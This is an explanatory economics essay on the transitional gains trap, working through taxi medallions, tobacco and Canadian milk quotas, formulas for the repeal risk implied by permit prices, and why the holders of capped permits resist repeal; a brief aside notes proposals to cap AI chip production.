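# The Transitional Gains Trap and the Difficulty of Lifting Caps on Scarce Capital Goods

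## How the benefit of a cap ends up in the price of a permit

A cap is a legal limit on how much of something people may produce, own or use. Governments have capped the number of taxis in a city, the number of shops that may sell liquor, and the milk or tobacco that farmers may sell. They usually enforce a cap through permits, each of which gives its holder the right to one unit of whatever the law limits; taxi medallions, liquor licences and farm quotas are all permits. Where customers would have bought more than the cap allows, prices rise, and a permit holder earns more each year than the same business would earn if anyone could enter it. That extra yearly income is the scarcity rent. ("Rent" here has nothing to do with tenancy. Economists use the word for whatever a producer receives above the least he would have accepted, which is the definition on the economics website Econlib.)

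Holders can usually sell their permits, and buyers will pay in advance for the extra income a permit brings. The benefit of the cap therefore moves into the price of the permit and goes to whoever held permits at the start. Everyone who buys afterwards pays full price, earns an ordinary return, and loses a great deal if the government lifts the cap. Current holders then have good reason to resist its removal, even after the purpose of the cap has gone. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) named this situation and used it to explain why many programmes meant to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else.

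### A licence worth $1 million

Suppose a city caps the number of taxis, and each licensed taxi earns $50,000 a year more than it would if anyone could run one. If other investments of similar risk return 5%, a licence will sell for $1 million, because $50,000 is 5% of $1 million. At $600,000, the extra income alone would give the buyer a return of more than 8% a year, and investors earning 5% elsewhere would bid the price up. At $1.2 million, the return would be just over 4%, and buyers would choose other investments instead.

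Economists use the term capitalization for the process by which an asset's expected future income becomes part of its price today. The scarcity value is the part of the price that exists only because of the cap. For the taxi licence, the whole million is scarcity value, since nobody would pay for a licence in a city that gave one to every applicant.

The city gave the original driver his licence free on the day the cap began, which made him $1 million richer that day. Tullock called this one-time gain the transitional gain. The driver can collect $50,000 a year by keeping the licence, or the same amount by selling it and investing the money at 5%.

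The other owner is a late buyer, who bought after the scarcity value was already in the price. She pays $1 million and receives $50,000 a year, which is what her money would have earned elsewhere. If she borrowed the million at 5%, interest takes the entire $50,000 and leaves her with an ordinary driver's wage. In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, Kay (2004) described the same result in the real taxi trade, where loan payments absorb the extra profit and leave today's drivers no better off than if the limits had never existed.

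Then the city repeals the cap. Anyone may now run a taxi, so the extra $50,000 disappears and every licence becomes worthless. The late buyer loses $1 million, which is either savings she earned elsewhere or money she still owes a bank. The original driver loses nothing if he sold her his licence. If he still holds it, he also loses $1 million, but this only returns him to where he stood before the cap, after some years of extra income.

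Kay put the price of a medallion, New York's taxi permit, at about $250,000 in 2004. By 2011 it had reached $1 million, and Rubin (2011), in *New York Taxis*, multiplied that by 13,237 cabs to get a total scarcity value of about $13 billion. Kay treated the value of a licence as a measure of how much worse off passengers are. Rubin argues that it understates their loss, because some people willing to pay for a ride never find a cab, and some buy cars they would not otherwise need.

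The same prices show that "late" is a matter of degree. A buyer who bought a medallion in 2004 and sold it in 2011 quadrupled his money. The city had held the number of cabs almost constant for more than 60 years while demand grew, so medallion prices rose over time, and an owner-driver who started after the Second World War could have retired in the 1990s on the gain. Strictly, only the growth that buyers failed to foresee made anyone unusually rich, because the price they paid would have included the growth they expected.

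Capitalization does not require a legal market. Kay noted that British taxi drivers sold their licences for up to £50,000 in some towns, even though the practice was frowned on. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, cites a newspaper report that a post as junior engineer in an Indian development authority cost a bribe of 10 million rupees. The applicant pays up front for the bribes he expects to collect. If competition for the post is stiff, he ends up with about what he could have earned elsewhere, and cleaning up the authority would destroy what he regards as an investment.

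### Tullock's argument

Tullock saw handing out special privileges to politically influential groups as a major activity of modern governments (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). But he noticed that many of the programmes that grant these privileges do not seem to succeed, since people in the favoured industry earn about as much as people elsewhere. An observer might conclude that such a programme never worked and that the industry would hardly miss it.

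Tullock's answer was that the programme did produce a real gain, but only for the people and companies in the industry when the government set it up. The market fully capitalized that gain, so those who came later had to buy their way in at a price that included it. *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?* (Moorhouse 1984) quotes his statement that the successors "will not normally make exceptional profits", but that cancelling the original gift will usually injure them. An industry can therefore truthfully report that the programme gives it no special profit and still fight hard to keep it, because the later owners paid for the gain when they bought in.

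The argument applies beyond taxis to any benefit that attaches to something people can acquire, such as farmland, provided they compete enough to bid up its price. The Independent Institute's *Gordon Tullock and the Transitional Gains Trap* gives the example of the American lemon industry, which in the 1930s received permission to run a cartel that held lemons off the market. The cartel made lemon land more valuable, and the farmers who owned the land at the time got the gain. Many farm programmes of this kind stayed in force after the Depression because removing them would cut the value of land that later farmers had bought at prices that fully reflected the benefit.

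The benefit of a cap can end up in the price of a permit even when the cap has a respectable motive. Cities often limit liquor outlets because they believe fewer outlets mean less trouble from drunks. Offsetting Behaviour's *Liquor traps* (2013) describes liquor permits as a case of the same trap, since a permit becomes an asset if the limit binds. The permit's price does not depend on whether the limit reduces drunkenness.

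Tullock thought it better never to enter the trap, because every way out is bad once the original holders have sold. Repeal without compensation takes money from later buyers rather than from those who first benefited. The Cleveland Fed's *Flat Taxes and the Limits to Reform* (1984) makes this point about tax breaks for homeowners, whose first beneficiaries had long since cashed in by selling their houses at higher prices. Kay thought it neither fair nor practicable to go after a retired cab driver who has spent the money. Alternatively, those who gain from repeal could compensate those who lose. They could in principle afford to, because passengers gain more than owners lose, but Offsetting Behaviour observes that voters regularly reject such payments when they can see them. Munger adds that once holders have given up the privilege, nobody has much reason to keep paying them for it, and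 holders know this beforehand.

AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023) reproduces Tullock's conclusion that past governments made bad mistakes, that "we are stuck with them", and that the most anyone can do is spare later generations more of the same. Adam Smith had made a similar point two centuries earlier in *The Wealth of Nations*, where he warned legislators against creating new monopolies because curing one disorder causes another. Smith was more hopeful than Tullock about escaping such traps, and recommended that governments remove tariffs slowly and "after a very long warning".

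Euvoluntary Exchange (2014) makes the obvious complaint about Tullock's moral, "never enter", which is that it is good advice to a government considering a new privilege but of little help to one that already has one. A second complaint is that a government may give up something valuable by following it. Tullock was writing about privileges that benefited only their holders, so the public lost nothing when a government refused to grant one. A cap on something dangerous gives the public some safety, and a government that refuses to impose it has to live with the danger. The trap is then one drawback to weigh against the cap's benefit, and it becomes worth asking how large that drawback is and whether the law can be written to reduce it.

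### Gains that nobody receives

In the taxi example, the original driver gains the full $1 million. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, doubted that the first people to receive permits usually do so well.

Tullock's main case was oil. In the 1970s OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, pushed up the price of oil, and the governments of Alaska and Saudi Arabia had more revenue than they could sensibly spend. Tullock thought the efficient course for Alaska was to give each citizen a certificate for about one part in 157,000 of all future oil royalties, which the owner could keep or sell. This would have given residents the entire value at once. Alaska considered paying out cash but worried that many people would move in from other states to collect it, and in the end it paid its citizens only a small annual sum. Most of the money went to investments, extra state services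 and lower taxes. Citizens had never been willing to pay for those extra services themselves, so Tullock inferred that they valued the services less than the money. Saudi Arabia spent heavily on developing a region that he considered among the hardest in the world to develop. Its ruling family did very well, but he thought even the family got far less than the cartel was worth on the day it began.

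Tullock measured none of this. He relied on observation and confident guesswork. In a footnote, for example, he reports that an Alaskan tribal corporation whose prospects he had doubted was now in financial trouble. He makes a fair case that waste can consume much of a transitional gain, but gives no basis for saying how much.

He argued that a transfer through government carries the ordinary burden of any tax or monopoly, and a further loss because recipients change their behaviour to qualify. People also spend money lobbying for the privilege or trying to avoid paying for it, and the benefit reaches its recipients inefficiently. He blamed this inefficiency partly on ignorance and partly on politics. Voters won't accept an open cash gift to a well-organised group, so its supporters design something complicated enough to hide it. He concluded that usually only the transitional gain is real,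 and that lobbying costs tend to consume even that.

Money wasted on lobbying for a cap doesn't make the cap easier to repeal. If the original taxi drivers had each spent $900,000 on lawyers and campaign donations to get the cap passed, each would have come out $100,000 ahead. The licences would still sell for $1 million, because buyers pay for the future $50,000 a year, whatever the seller once spent, and repeal would still cost each owner $1 million. The price of a permit therefore shows what its present holder stands to lose, but it is a poor guide to what anybody gained.

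### Rights that last and machines that wear out

A taxi licence never wears out, so when a cab does after a few years, the owner scraps it and moves the licence to a new one. According to the Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated*, entry restrictions are the only source of the licence's value. If the restrictions ended, its price would fall to zero.

The income from a permit lasts only as long as the government keeps the cap, and buyers know that. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published figures from a 1990s study in which the income from leasing out a New York taxi medallion for ever was worth $240,000 at a 5% discount rate, while medallions sold for $100,000. On that reading, the price already included a large discount for the risk of repeal, and the city would owe buyers nothing if it lifted the cap. This is a serious argument about fairness, but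 it does much less to weaken resistance to repeal, since an owner who paid $100,000 will still fight to avoid losing that money.

Unlike a permit, a machine under a cap does useful work with or without the cap. Its price is the ordinary cost of making it plus a scarcity value, and repeal removes only the scarcity value. That value also shrinks as the machine ages. Suppose a machine lasts five years and the cap lets it earn an extra $50,000 in each of them. At a 5% discount rate, its scarcity value is about $216,000 when new, about $93,000 after three years, and zero after five.

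The difference is clearest when a government gives notice. If it announces today that the cap will end in five years, and the scarcity rent holds up until then, the owner of such a machine loses nothing, because the machine will be scrap by that date. The owner of the $1 million licence immediately loses about $784,000, the present value of the income the licence would have earned after the fifth year.

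Caps on machines can also create the trap. Suppose the law lets a company make 1,000 of these machines a year and customers compete to buy them. The company can charge about $216,000 above cost for each, or some $216 million a year, for as long as the cap lasts. The asset that never wears out is now the company's permission to manufacture. Investors will capitalize its value into the company's share price, and anyone who buys shares afterwards is a late buyer, like the woman with the taxi licence.

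An AI chip is a processor built to carry out the huge numbers of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. Some researchers propose a legal cap on how many of the most advanced chips manufacturers may produce, to slow the development of dangerous systems. The chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, but the right to make them does not.

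## Measuring how much of a price is scarcity value

A government that wants to end a cap first needs to know what the holders would lose. For a permit, the market price is a good starting point, because all of it is scarcity value. The taxi licence sold for $1 million because buyers assumed that the cap would last forever and that the extra $50,000 a year would never change. Real buyers don't assume either, so they pay more or less than that.

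### The price of a permit

Let P be the price of the permit and R the scarcity rent it will earn over the next year. Let r be the yearly return available on other investments of similar risk, apart from the chance of repeal. The repeal risk, λ, is the yearly probability, as owners judge it, that the cap will end and leave the permit worthless, and g is the yearly rate at which owners expect the rent to grow while the cap lasts.

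Over a year, an owner collects R and expects the permit to gain gP in value, but she also runs a risk λ of losing P. Buyers bid the price up or down until the expected total matches the ordinary return, rP. So R + gP − λP = rP, and solving for the price gives:

P = R / (r + λ − g)

If the ordinary return r is 5%, the annual risk λ that the cap is lifted is 10%, and buyers expect no growth, a licence that earns $50,000 a year is worth $50,000 / 0.15, or about $333,000. Its buyer earns 15% a year for as long as the cap survives. Five points of that are the ordinary return, and the other ten compensate her for the risk of losing the licence's whole value.

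An analyst can often observe P and R but never λ, so the formula can also be used to estimate λ. If the licence sells for $500,000, the rent is 10% of the price, and subtracting the 5% ordinary return leaves an implied repeal risk of 5% a year. The Cato Institute's New York figures from the 1990s work out to a rent of $12,000 a year on a $100,000 medallion, or 12% of the price. If buyers expected flat rents, that implies a repeal risk of about 7% a year.

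The sooner owners expect a cap to end, the less they lose when it does. At a repeal risk of 50% a year, a licence that was worth $1 million when nobody expected repeal is worth only about $91,000. Whoever owned the licence while expectations were shifting has already lost the difference. Repealing the cap at that point destroys the remaining $91,000 per licence, rather than the full $1 million.

### The price of a machine

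A machine's scarcity value is the present value of the rent for the years it has left. If T is the number of those years and the rent stays level, the scarcity value V is:

V = R × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^T] / r

This is the formula behind the earlier figures of $216,000 for a new machine with five years to run and $93,000 for one with two. It also gives the value of a permit whose cap will end on a fixed date T years away. To allow for repeal risk, replace r with r + λ. (V leaves out the ordinary cost of making the machine.)

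Repeal risk reduces the scarcity value of a short-lived machine much less than that of a permanent licence. Raising λ from zero to 10% cuts the value of the permanent licence by two-thirds, from $1 million to $333,000. The same change cuts the scarcity value of a new five-year machine by less than a quarter, from $216,000 to about $168,000, because most of its rent arrives before repeal is likely. The price of a short-lived machine is therefore poor evidence of how long buyers expect a cap to last, and the price of a permanent right, such as permission to manufacture, is better.

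### What tobacco leases imply

Farm quotas are the best place to try the formula on real prices, because farmers both lease and sell them. The yearly lease price directly measures R, and the sale price is P.

Quotas limited American tobacco sales from 1938 until 2004. Shortly before the programme ended, quotas rented for 50 to 60 cents a pound per year and sold for at most $6 a pound, according to the Foundation for Economic Education. The annual rent was at least 8% to 10% of the price. Buyers who could earn 5% elsewhere and never expected repeal would have paid at least $10, so the lower price implies that buyers saw a repeal risk of at least 3% to 5% a year.

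A rougher comparison is possible for the years around 1980. Seagraves and Williams, in *Returns To Investors In Flue-Cured Tobacco Allotments 1975-1980*, estimated that a pound of quota was worth about $3.50 in eleven counties of eastern North Carolina. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported an average rent of 39 cents a pound for the same type of tobacco in 1981, or about 11% of that value. The two figures cover different places and slightly different years, and because inflation was high, the 11% should only be compared with an inflation-adjusted return. At a 5% real return, with rents that kept pace with inflation, it implies a repeal risk of around 6% a year.

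The later estimate has a more interesting problem. FEE notes that the $6 price came amid speculation about a buyout, in which the government would pay owners to give up their quotas. The formula above treats repeal as a total loss. If owners expect to get back a fraction k of the price when the cap ends, their yearly expected loss is only λ(1 − k)P, and the formula becomes:

P = R / (r + λ(1 − k) − g)

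We can then estimate only λ(1 − k) from prices, not λ and k separately. A $500,000 price for a taxi licence is consistent with a 5% risk of repeal without compensation, or with a 10% risk of repeal with half the price refunded. *The Not-So-Simple Economics of Production Quota Buyouts* (Schmitz, Haynes and Schmitz, 2016) reports that tobacco quota owners received $7 a pound, more than the market price of the quota. Anyone who foresaw this would have paid more for a quota as repeal became more likely. A high permit price can therefore mean that owners expect the cap to last, or that they expect it to be repealed with generous compensation.

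### What Canadian milk quotas imply

Canadian dairy farmers need a quota to sell milk. In Alberta, where the quota price is a true market price, the quota for one average cow cost roughly C$44,000 in November 2022, according to Barichello (2022) in *Pulling Back the Veil*. Barichello has applied a version of the formula to Canadian quotas for three decades. In his version, an owner also loses the year's rent if repeal comes during that year, so R becomes R(1 − λ). This lowers the implied repeal risk of the $500,000 licence only slightly, from 5% to about 4.5%.

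Barichello estimates that repeal risk fell from about 20% a year in the 1980s to an average of 15% between 1998 and 2009, 7% in 2021 and 3% in 2022. He takes the 2022 figure as a sign that farmers saw little danger of a significant change in policy. For comparison, he reports a risk of 14% between 1998 and 2009 for quotas in British Columbia's sablefish fishery.

The prices are hard to explain by rents alone. In 2010, the right to sell one kilogram of butterfat a year cost C$100 in Alberta and rented for C$9.88. By 2022 the price had risen to about C$136 and the rent had fallen to C$7.05, so the rent fell from about 10% of the price to about 5%. After inflation, prices rose by 0.9% a year between 2009 and 2022 while rents fell by 5% a year. When Barichello tested whether rents alone explained prices, he found no statistically significant relationship.

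Farmers may have become more confident that the cap would last, or they may have expected to gain from growth. Barichello stresses growth. Over the previous ten years, quota prices had risen by 2.87% a year. Farmers had also received free additions to their quotas, averaging 2.60% a year, as the national total expanded. He adds the two for an expected growth rate of 5.47%, and uses a prime interest rate of 2.45% for r.

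However, putting those inputs into his formula with the 2022 price and rent gives a repeal risk of between 7% and 8%, not 3%. The formula gives about 3% if g is 0.9%, the growth rate of quota prices after inflation. If farmers instead expected rents to keep falling as they had since 2010, by nearly 3% a year before inflation, the implied repeal risk is about zero. The implied risk therefore ranges from about zero to 8% depending on g, which nobody can observe, and Barichello warns that his estimate is sensitive to errors in g. A growth rate above the interest rate is also hard to defend as a permanent expectation, because without repeal risk it would make the quota infinitely valuable.

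The broad decline is easier to believe than any single year's figure. Even 8% is far below the 20% of the 1980s, and expecting a quota to grow in value for many years already assumes the cap will survive. Barichello, Vercammen and Zammit‐Maempel (2024), in *Are milk quota prices a rational investment?*, later tested a fuller model that included interest rates and expected growth as well as rents, using Alberta data from 2009 to 2023. All the variables had the predicted effect and were highly significant, except expected quota additions when entered separately. So farmers do seem to price quotas as financial assets, even though the rent alone is a poor guide to what they will pay.

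Falling repeal risk deepens the trap. At a 5% return, a taxi licence that earns $50,000 a year is worth $200,000 if owners put the repeal risk at 20%, and $625,000 if they put it at 3%. The cap and the yearly rent are the same, but owners who trust the government to keep the cap have about three times as much to lose. Greater policy uncertainty has the opposite effect. Wilson and Sumner's *Explaining variations in the price of dairy quota*, a study of 29 years of California milk quota prices, found that the rate of return on quota rose in periods of policy uncertainty, as it would if buyers demanded more rent for each dollar they put at risk. Changes in the monthly income from quota had an even larger effect on its price.

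### Prices that mislead

In many places, nobody sells the permit by itself. For most of the tobacco programme's history, a buyer had to buy the farm along with its quota, so the sale price also covered land, buildings and standing timber. Comparing many farm sales can separate out the value of the quota. If two farms are alike except that one has 10,000 more pounds of quota, the difference in price is what buyers paid for those pounds. Seagraves and Williams separated quota from buildings, timber and land this way. Skees (1989) did the same for burley, another type of tobacco, and found that quota values changed by as much as 75% between some years. An estimate from a single year's sales could therefore be badly wrong by the time a legislature votes. The value of a taxi or liquor permit also has to be separated from the sale price of the business, which includes vehicles, stock and regular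 customers that the owner would still have after repeal.

Even a price for the permit alone may come from a very small market. Tobacco quota could not be transferred out of its county, and GAO found leases ranging from 25 to 80 cents a pound in the flue-cured areas it sampled. Rucker, Thurman and Sumner (1995), in *Restricting the Market for Quota*, used North Carolina data to estimate what such limits on transfer cost. They found that the total loss to the economy was small but the effects on who gained and who lost were substantial. A national average would therefore misstate what many individual owners had at stake. Burley growers had no permanent quota market until 1991, according to the University of Kentucky, so before then the quota's value could be inferred only from lease prices.

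Price ceilings hide scarcity value. Ontario limits the price of milk quota to C$24,000 for each kilogram of butterfat a day. In January 2025, the same amount of quota sold in Alberta for about C$56,500, according to The Bullvine, a dairy trade publication. Farmers in both provinces sell into the same national milk pool. An Ontario farmer who would refuse to sell quota at C$24,000 stands to lose more than that if the system ends, but the official price doesn't show how much more.

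Easy credit has the opposite effect. Suppose the taxi licence that earns $50,000 a year sells for $1.25 million. The rent is then 4% of the price, and subtracting a 5% return gives a repeal risk of minus 1%, which is impossible. Buyers must expect the rent to grow, or lenders must be charging them less than 5%. If cheap loans are the reason, $250,000 of the price would disappear when credit tightened, even if the cap stayed. Repeal would not be to blame for that part of the owner's loss, and she would still owe the money she had borrowed. Wilson and Sumner found that the cash available to quota owners affected quota prices in California, so a permit's price partly reflects its owners' finances.

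One way to check an estimate of rent based on price is to compare it with an estimate based on the holders' income. *Quotas in General Equilibrium* (Baqaee and Sangani, 2025) does this for New York taxis as ride-hailing companies entered the market. Between 2014 and 2019, the fall in medallion prices corresponded to a loss of about $37,000 a year in rent, and each taxi's revenue fell by about $40,000 a year. The two estimates are close, although revenue is a cruder measure because it also changes for reasons unrelated to the cap.

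Prices can also adjust slowly. Veeman and Dong (1995), in *The Economics of a Regulated Dairy Market*, estimated that a 1% change in the milk price moved Ontario quota values by only 0.36% immediately and by about 6% over four years. The eventual change is large because the rent is only the part of the milk price left after costs. In Barichello's Alberta figures for 2022, milk sold for C$91.55 per 100 litres and the rent was C$26.42, so a 1% fall in the milk price would cut the rent by about 3.5% if costs stayed the same. An analyst who measures a reform's effect from quota prices in the following month will probably miss most of it.

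Some permits are worth nothing because the cap doesn't bind, so the yearly rent applies only to units that somebody would use. Ontario's tobacco growers held a basic quota of about 271 million pounds, which had barely changed for decades. A second, annual quota set what they could actually sell, and by 2009 production was down to 22 million pounds. That year the Canadian government bought the growers out on the basis of their basic quota. Schmitz and colleagues estimate that this cost about US$252 million, while the quota that limited production was worth about US$20 million.

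Permit holders can lose more from repeal than the industry as a whole. Suppose milk sells for $90 and the costliest unit produced under the cap costs $65, so the rent is $25. After repeal, farmers produce more at rising cost, and the price settles at $75. An owner who leases her quota to others loses the full $25 a unit. A farmer who uses his own quota also loses $25 as its owner, but he recovers $10 as a farmer, because the price he receives net of the rent rises from $65 to $75. Schmitz and colleagues show more generally that producers gain less from a quota than the quota is worth. The total value of permits therefore measures what owners would lose on their permits, but it overstates the net loss to those who also work under them.

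### Estimating the share of late buyers

Late buyers paid for the scarcity value, so a government considering compensation will want to know how many holders bought late. Turnover, the share of permits that change hands each year, is evidence of this. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Monthly trade of milk quota by province* (2024) lists the quantity of quota traded, its average price and the total value. Dividing the quantity traded over twelve months by the province's total quota gives the yearly turnover rate.

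Suppose 3% of permits are sold each year and the cap began 30 years ago. If every permit is equally likely to sell in any year, the share that has never been sold is 0.97^30, or about 40%, and late buyers hold the other 60%. Multiplying 3% by 30 years gives 90%, which is too high because it counts a permit again each time it is resold.

Permits aren't equally likely to sell, though. Some families keep theirs for generations, while investors trade others every few years. If half the permits never sell and the other half turn over at 6% a year, total turnover is still 3%, but late buyers hold only 42% of permits. A government that plans to end a cap has good reason to keep a register of each permit's last sale, because yearly totals don't show how unevenly permits sell.

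The register doesn't always show who paid for the scarcity value. An heir appears as a new owner but paid nothing. When a company owns permits, investors can buy its shares at a price that includes the scarcity value, and the register will still show the original holder. Owners can also receive additional quota for free. Canada's total milk quota grew by 29% between 2011 and 2021, so a farmer who bought all his quota by 2011 and then received his proportional share of the increase would have got more than a fifth of his 2021 holding without paying for it directly. Whether he paid indirectly depends on whether the 2011 price already included the additions that buyers expected.

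The date of purchase matters too, because a buyer who paid a price discounted for repeal risk gradually earns her money back. If the woman who pays $333,000 for the taxi licence at a 10% repeal risk charges herself 5% interest on the unrecovered balance, the $50,000 a year repays her almost completely after eight years. Although 60% of holders paid for their permits, at an annual turnover of 3%, with every permit equally likely to sell, only about 22% bought within the last eight years and are still out of pocket.

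This distinction could help a government decide whom it should compensate, but it is much less useful for predicting who will resist lifting the cap, because an owner who recovered her money years ago still loses a $333,000 asset when it ends.

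## Working out who will oppose lifting a cap

The price of a permit shows what its owner would lose if the cap ended. A government planning to end the cap also needs to know who else would lose and how effectively all the losers could resist. Lenders often have a stake in permits they do not own, and some people who use permits every day would be better off without the cap.

### Who loses, and how much trouble they can cause

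Late buyers and original holders lose the same amount on each permit, but late buyers usually owe money on theirs. If the late buyer of the $1 million taxi licence borrowed $700,000, she still owes it after repeal and has only a driver's wage to repay it. The original driver loses his retirement fund, but she is likely to fight harder than he is. She also makes a better spokesperson, since nobody can accuse her of receiving a gift.

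Her bank loses nothing as long as she keeps paying. But if she defaults after repeal, it can seize only a worthless licence. It may be in trouble long before then, because if talk of repeal pushes the licence price down to $600,000, her loan is already larger than its security. Lenders are few, employ lawyers and meet regulators regularly, so they organise easily. They fight harder when more of their lending is secured on permits. A national bank can absorb the loss, but a lender that specialises in one kind of permit, as some did in New York taxi medallions, may not survive it.

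People who lease their permits to others lose the most per unit, and their tenants may gain. In the earlier milk example, a farmer who leases all his quota would keep $75 a unit after repeal instead of $65, while his landlord would lose the whole $25 rent. The two have opposite interests, though an industry association may claim to speak for both. Landlords who have retired or moved away are harder to bring to a meeting than working farmers, but a tenant may hesitate to campaign against a landlord who can refuse to renew his lease.

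Lifting a cap also reduces government revenue if the government auctions permits or taxes their sale. A city that sold licences last year will face angry buyers who say it took their money and then destroyed the value of what it sold them. A finance ministry can object before the proposal becomes public, without having to lobby.

Employees are easy to overlook as opponents because they own no permits. Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, concluded that unionised workers were the main losers when the US Congress deregulated trucking and airlines. Truckers' hourly earnings rose 13.9% between 1980 and 1984, compared with 25.1% across private non-farm employment. Crandall attributes the unions' failure to stop the legislation partly to the declining strength of the union movement.

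### Canada's milk quotas

Canada's dairy system, which Canadians call supply management, has survived decades of criticism from economists and trading partners. Officials estimate how much milk Canadians will buy and set the national quota to match, and provincial boards divide it among farmers. Farm prices are based largely on production costs, which gives farmers a predictable return. Tariffs of more than 200% keep out most dairy imports beyond a set quantity. Without these tariffs the quota would be worth little, because processors and shops would buy cheaper foreign products. Trade negotiators can therefore destroy much of the quota's value by agreeing to lower the tariffs, even if the quota doesn't change.

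Farmers buy quota by the kilogram of butterfat a day, roughly the output of one cow. Together they hold a little over one million kilograms, worth about C$26 billion at Ontario's ceiling of C$24,000 a kilogram and about C$60 billion at the Alberta price of C$56,500. The Alberta price comes from a small market that might collapse if many farmers sold at once, but the amount at stake is large at either price.

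In 2022, when the quota for one cow cost about C$44,000, an Alberta farmer with 100 cows held quota worth about C$4.4 million. At that year's lease prices, it earned a rent of about C$228,000. If he borrowed half the price at 5%, he paid C$110,000 a year in interest. Repeal would end the rent but not the interest, although he might recover some of his loss as a farmer. The federal government would share the risk because it owns Farm Credit Canada, a major lender to farms.

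Farmers have a serious case for the system. It protects them from the sudden price falls that dairy farmers elsewhere face and avoids large surpluses. Dairy farmers must sell a perishable product every day, usually to one of a few large processors, so they would have little bargaining power alone. Farmers also argue that the system keeps medium-sized farms going in rural Quebec and Ontario, and that consumers pay for it at the shop, whereas other countries subsidise their farmers through taxes. If Canada opened its border, its farmers would compete with some of those subsidised farms. Many Canadian farmers also bought quota in good faith under rules that successive governments promised to keep.

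The stability argument supports matching production to demand, but it does less to justify the size of the rent, which in Alberta in 2022 was about C$26 of the C$92 that farmers received for 100 litres. A young farmer who has to buy quota pays that rent to a lender or a retiring farmer, so the rent does little to make his own farm secure. Taxpayers have also started to contribute, since the federal government promised dairy farmers C$1.75 billion in 2019 to compensate them for trade agreements that opened part of the market to imports. The good-faith argument is stronger, but it supports compensating farmers as much as keeping the cap.

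### Concentrated losses

The usual explanation of why such caps survive comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake. If Alberta's rent applied to all of Canada's roughly 9.5 billion litres of milk, it would come to about C$2.5 billion a year, or about C$60 for each resident and more than C$250,000 for each of the country's fewer than 10,000 dairy farms. A consumer who spends a day campaigning for repeal probably gives up more than the C$60 or so he would save in a year. He would also get the savings if he stayed at home and others campaigned. Holcombe (2018) describes a similar divide between groups that can easily bargain over policy and groups that cannot.

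Farmers' votes also count for more in some places than others. Nearly half of Canada's dairy farms are in Quebec, where every major party supports the system. In 2017, Maxime Bernier ran for the leadership of the federal Conservative Party on a promise to phase it out and compensate farmers through a temporary levy. He lost by less than two percentage points after dairy farmers joined the party to support his main rival. A few thousand determined members can decide a contest that close, though other causes could have mattered too.

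Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, raise a strong objection to this explanation. If farmers are organised well enough to keep a cap, they were presumably organised well enough to get one. The cap would then exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it, so its earlier introduction doesn't explain why it exists now. To explain persistence, a theory has to show how adopting a policy changes the balance of power in its favour.

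A cap can create opposition to its own removal by making the winners easier to find. Coate and Morris mention, without developing it, the argument that a policy can show its beneficiaries who else benefits, which makes it easier for them to organise. The argument fits permits well because a quota system requires a list of every holder. Canadian dairy farmers, for example, already belong to provincial boards that manage the sale of their milk. Before the cap, somebody would have had to find these farmers and persuade them that they had a common interest.

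Crandall's study of American deregulation supports the idea that the size of the rent affects whether a cap is lifted. The economists who blamed regulation on well-organised industries had not predicted that Congress would deregulate anything, yet it deregulated trucking and airlines within a few years. Crandall points out that owners in both industries had little to lose. Airlines earned no large rents from regulation. Trucking companies held operating rights worth only 15% to 20% of yearly revenue, and deregulation transferred perhaps $400 million from their owners to customers. In television, by contrast, Crandall had estimated that capitalized rents exceeded the cost of replacing the industry's equipment, and Congress barely discussed removing the limits on stations.

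But large rents did not always survive. Telephone companies lost their protection through the courts and regulatory decisions whose consequences nobody foresaw. Officials and judges deregulated cable television over broadcasters' objections. Crandall concludes that large rents block repeal by Congress, but that other institutions may still end them. He compares only a handful of industries, after the fact, and admits that his evidence doesn't explain why the losers could not persuade Congress to restore what they had lost. His conclusion is still useful to a government planning repeal, because the route it chooses affects which opponents matter.

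In a 1978 article on deregulation, Tullock advised reformers to forgive monopolists their past profits and buy them off. But the owners with the strongest reason to resist are also the most expensive to compensate. Crandall noted that in television and natural gas, the payments would have had to be enormous.

### Investments made because of the cap

Coate and Morris's own explanation is that people invest to benefit from a policy and then have more to lose if it ends. Their model has two periods, one business, and a politician who accepts contributions. The following numbers, chosen to fit the model, show how it works.

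A farmer can earn $100,000 a year growing grain. Dairy farming would earn him $130,000 under a cap and $70,000 without one, and it costs him $20,000 to switch either way. The cap costs the public $80,000 a year. The politician will sacrifice $2 of the country's total wealth for $1 of his own.

Suppose first that the farmer grows grain. With the cap, he would switch and earn $110,000 after the cost of switching, so the cap is worth $10,000 to him. The country would lose $70,000, the $80,000 public cost minus the farmer's gain. The politician wants at least $35,000 to accept that loss, which is more than the cap is worth to the farmer, so he won't pay and there is no cap.

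Now suppose an earlier government introduced the cap and the farmer spent his money in the first period on switching to dairy, with everything else unchanged. If the cap ends, he must spend $20,000 to return to grain, leaving him with $80,000 instead of $130,000, so the cap is now worth $50,000 to him. Keeping it costs the country only $30,000, because he avoids the cost of switching back. The politician therefore wants just $15,000 to keep the cap, and it stays because the farmer is willing to pay that.

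The result depends on Coate and Morris's assumption that only the business can lobby. If consumers could organise easily, they would outbid the farmer, since the cap costs them more than it is worth to him. The model therefore still relies on Olson's argument, even though it corrects it. The model also predicts that caps will last longer where holders have made larger investments they cannot recover, such as milking parlours with no other use. If so, a cap should be easier to lift in its first few years than after a generation of building.

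The model applies less well to permits themselves. The woman who paid $1 million for a taxi licence cannot recover that money after repeal, but the seller received the same $1 million, and the purchase built nothing. The purchase moved the potential loss from him to her without increasing the total at stake. It may still increase resistance, because she owes money and because people often fight harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Coate and Morris think this second explanation is plausible in some cases but hard to test in general, because it is unclear what people regard as theirs to lose.

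Their model also shows why a government might refuse a useful cap. Suppose the cap would benefit the public for only one period. A politician who foresees that the farmer will invest and then lobby to keep the cap may refuse to introduce it, even if everyone could have gained from a truly temporary one, and no permit price would reflect that loss.

### Uncertainty about who will gain

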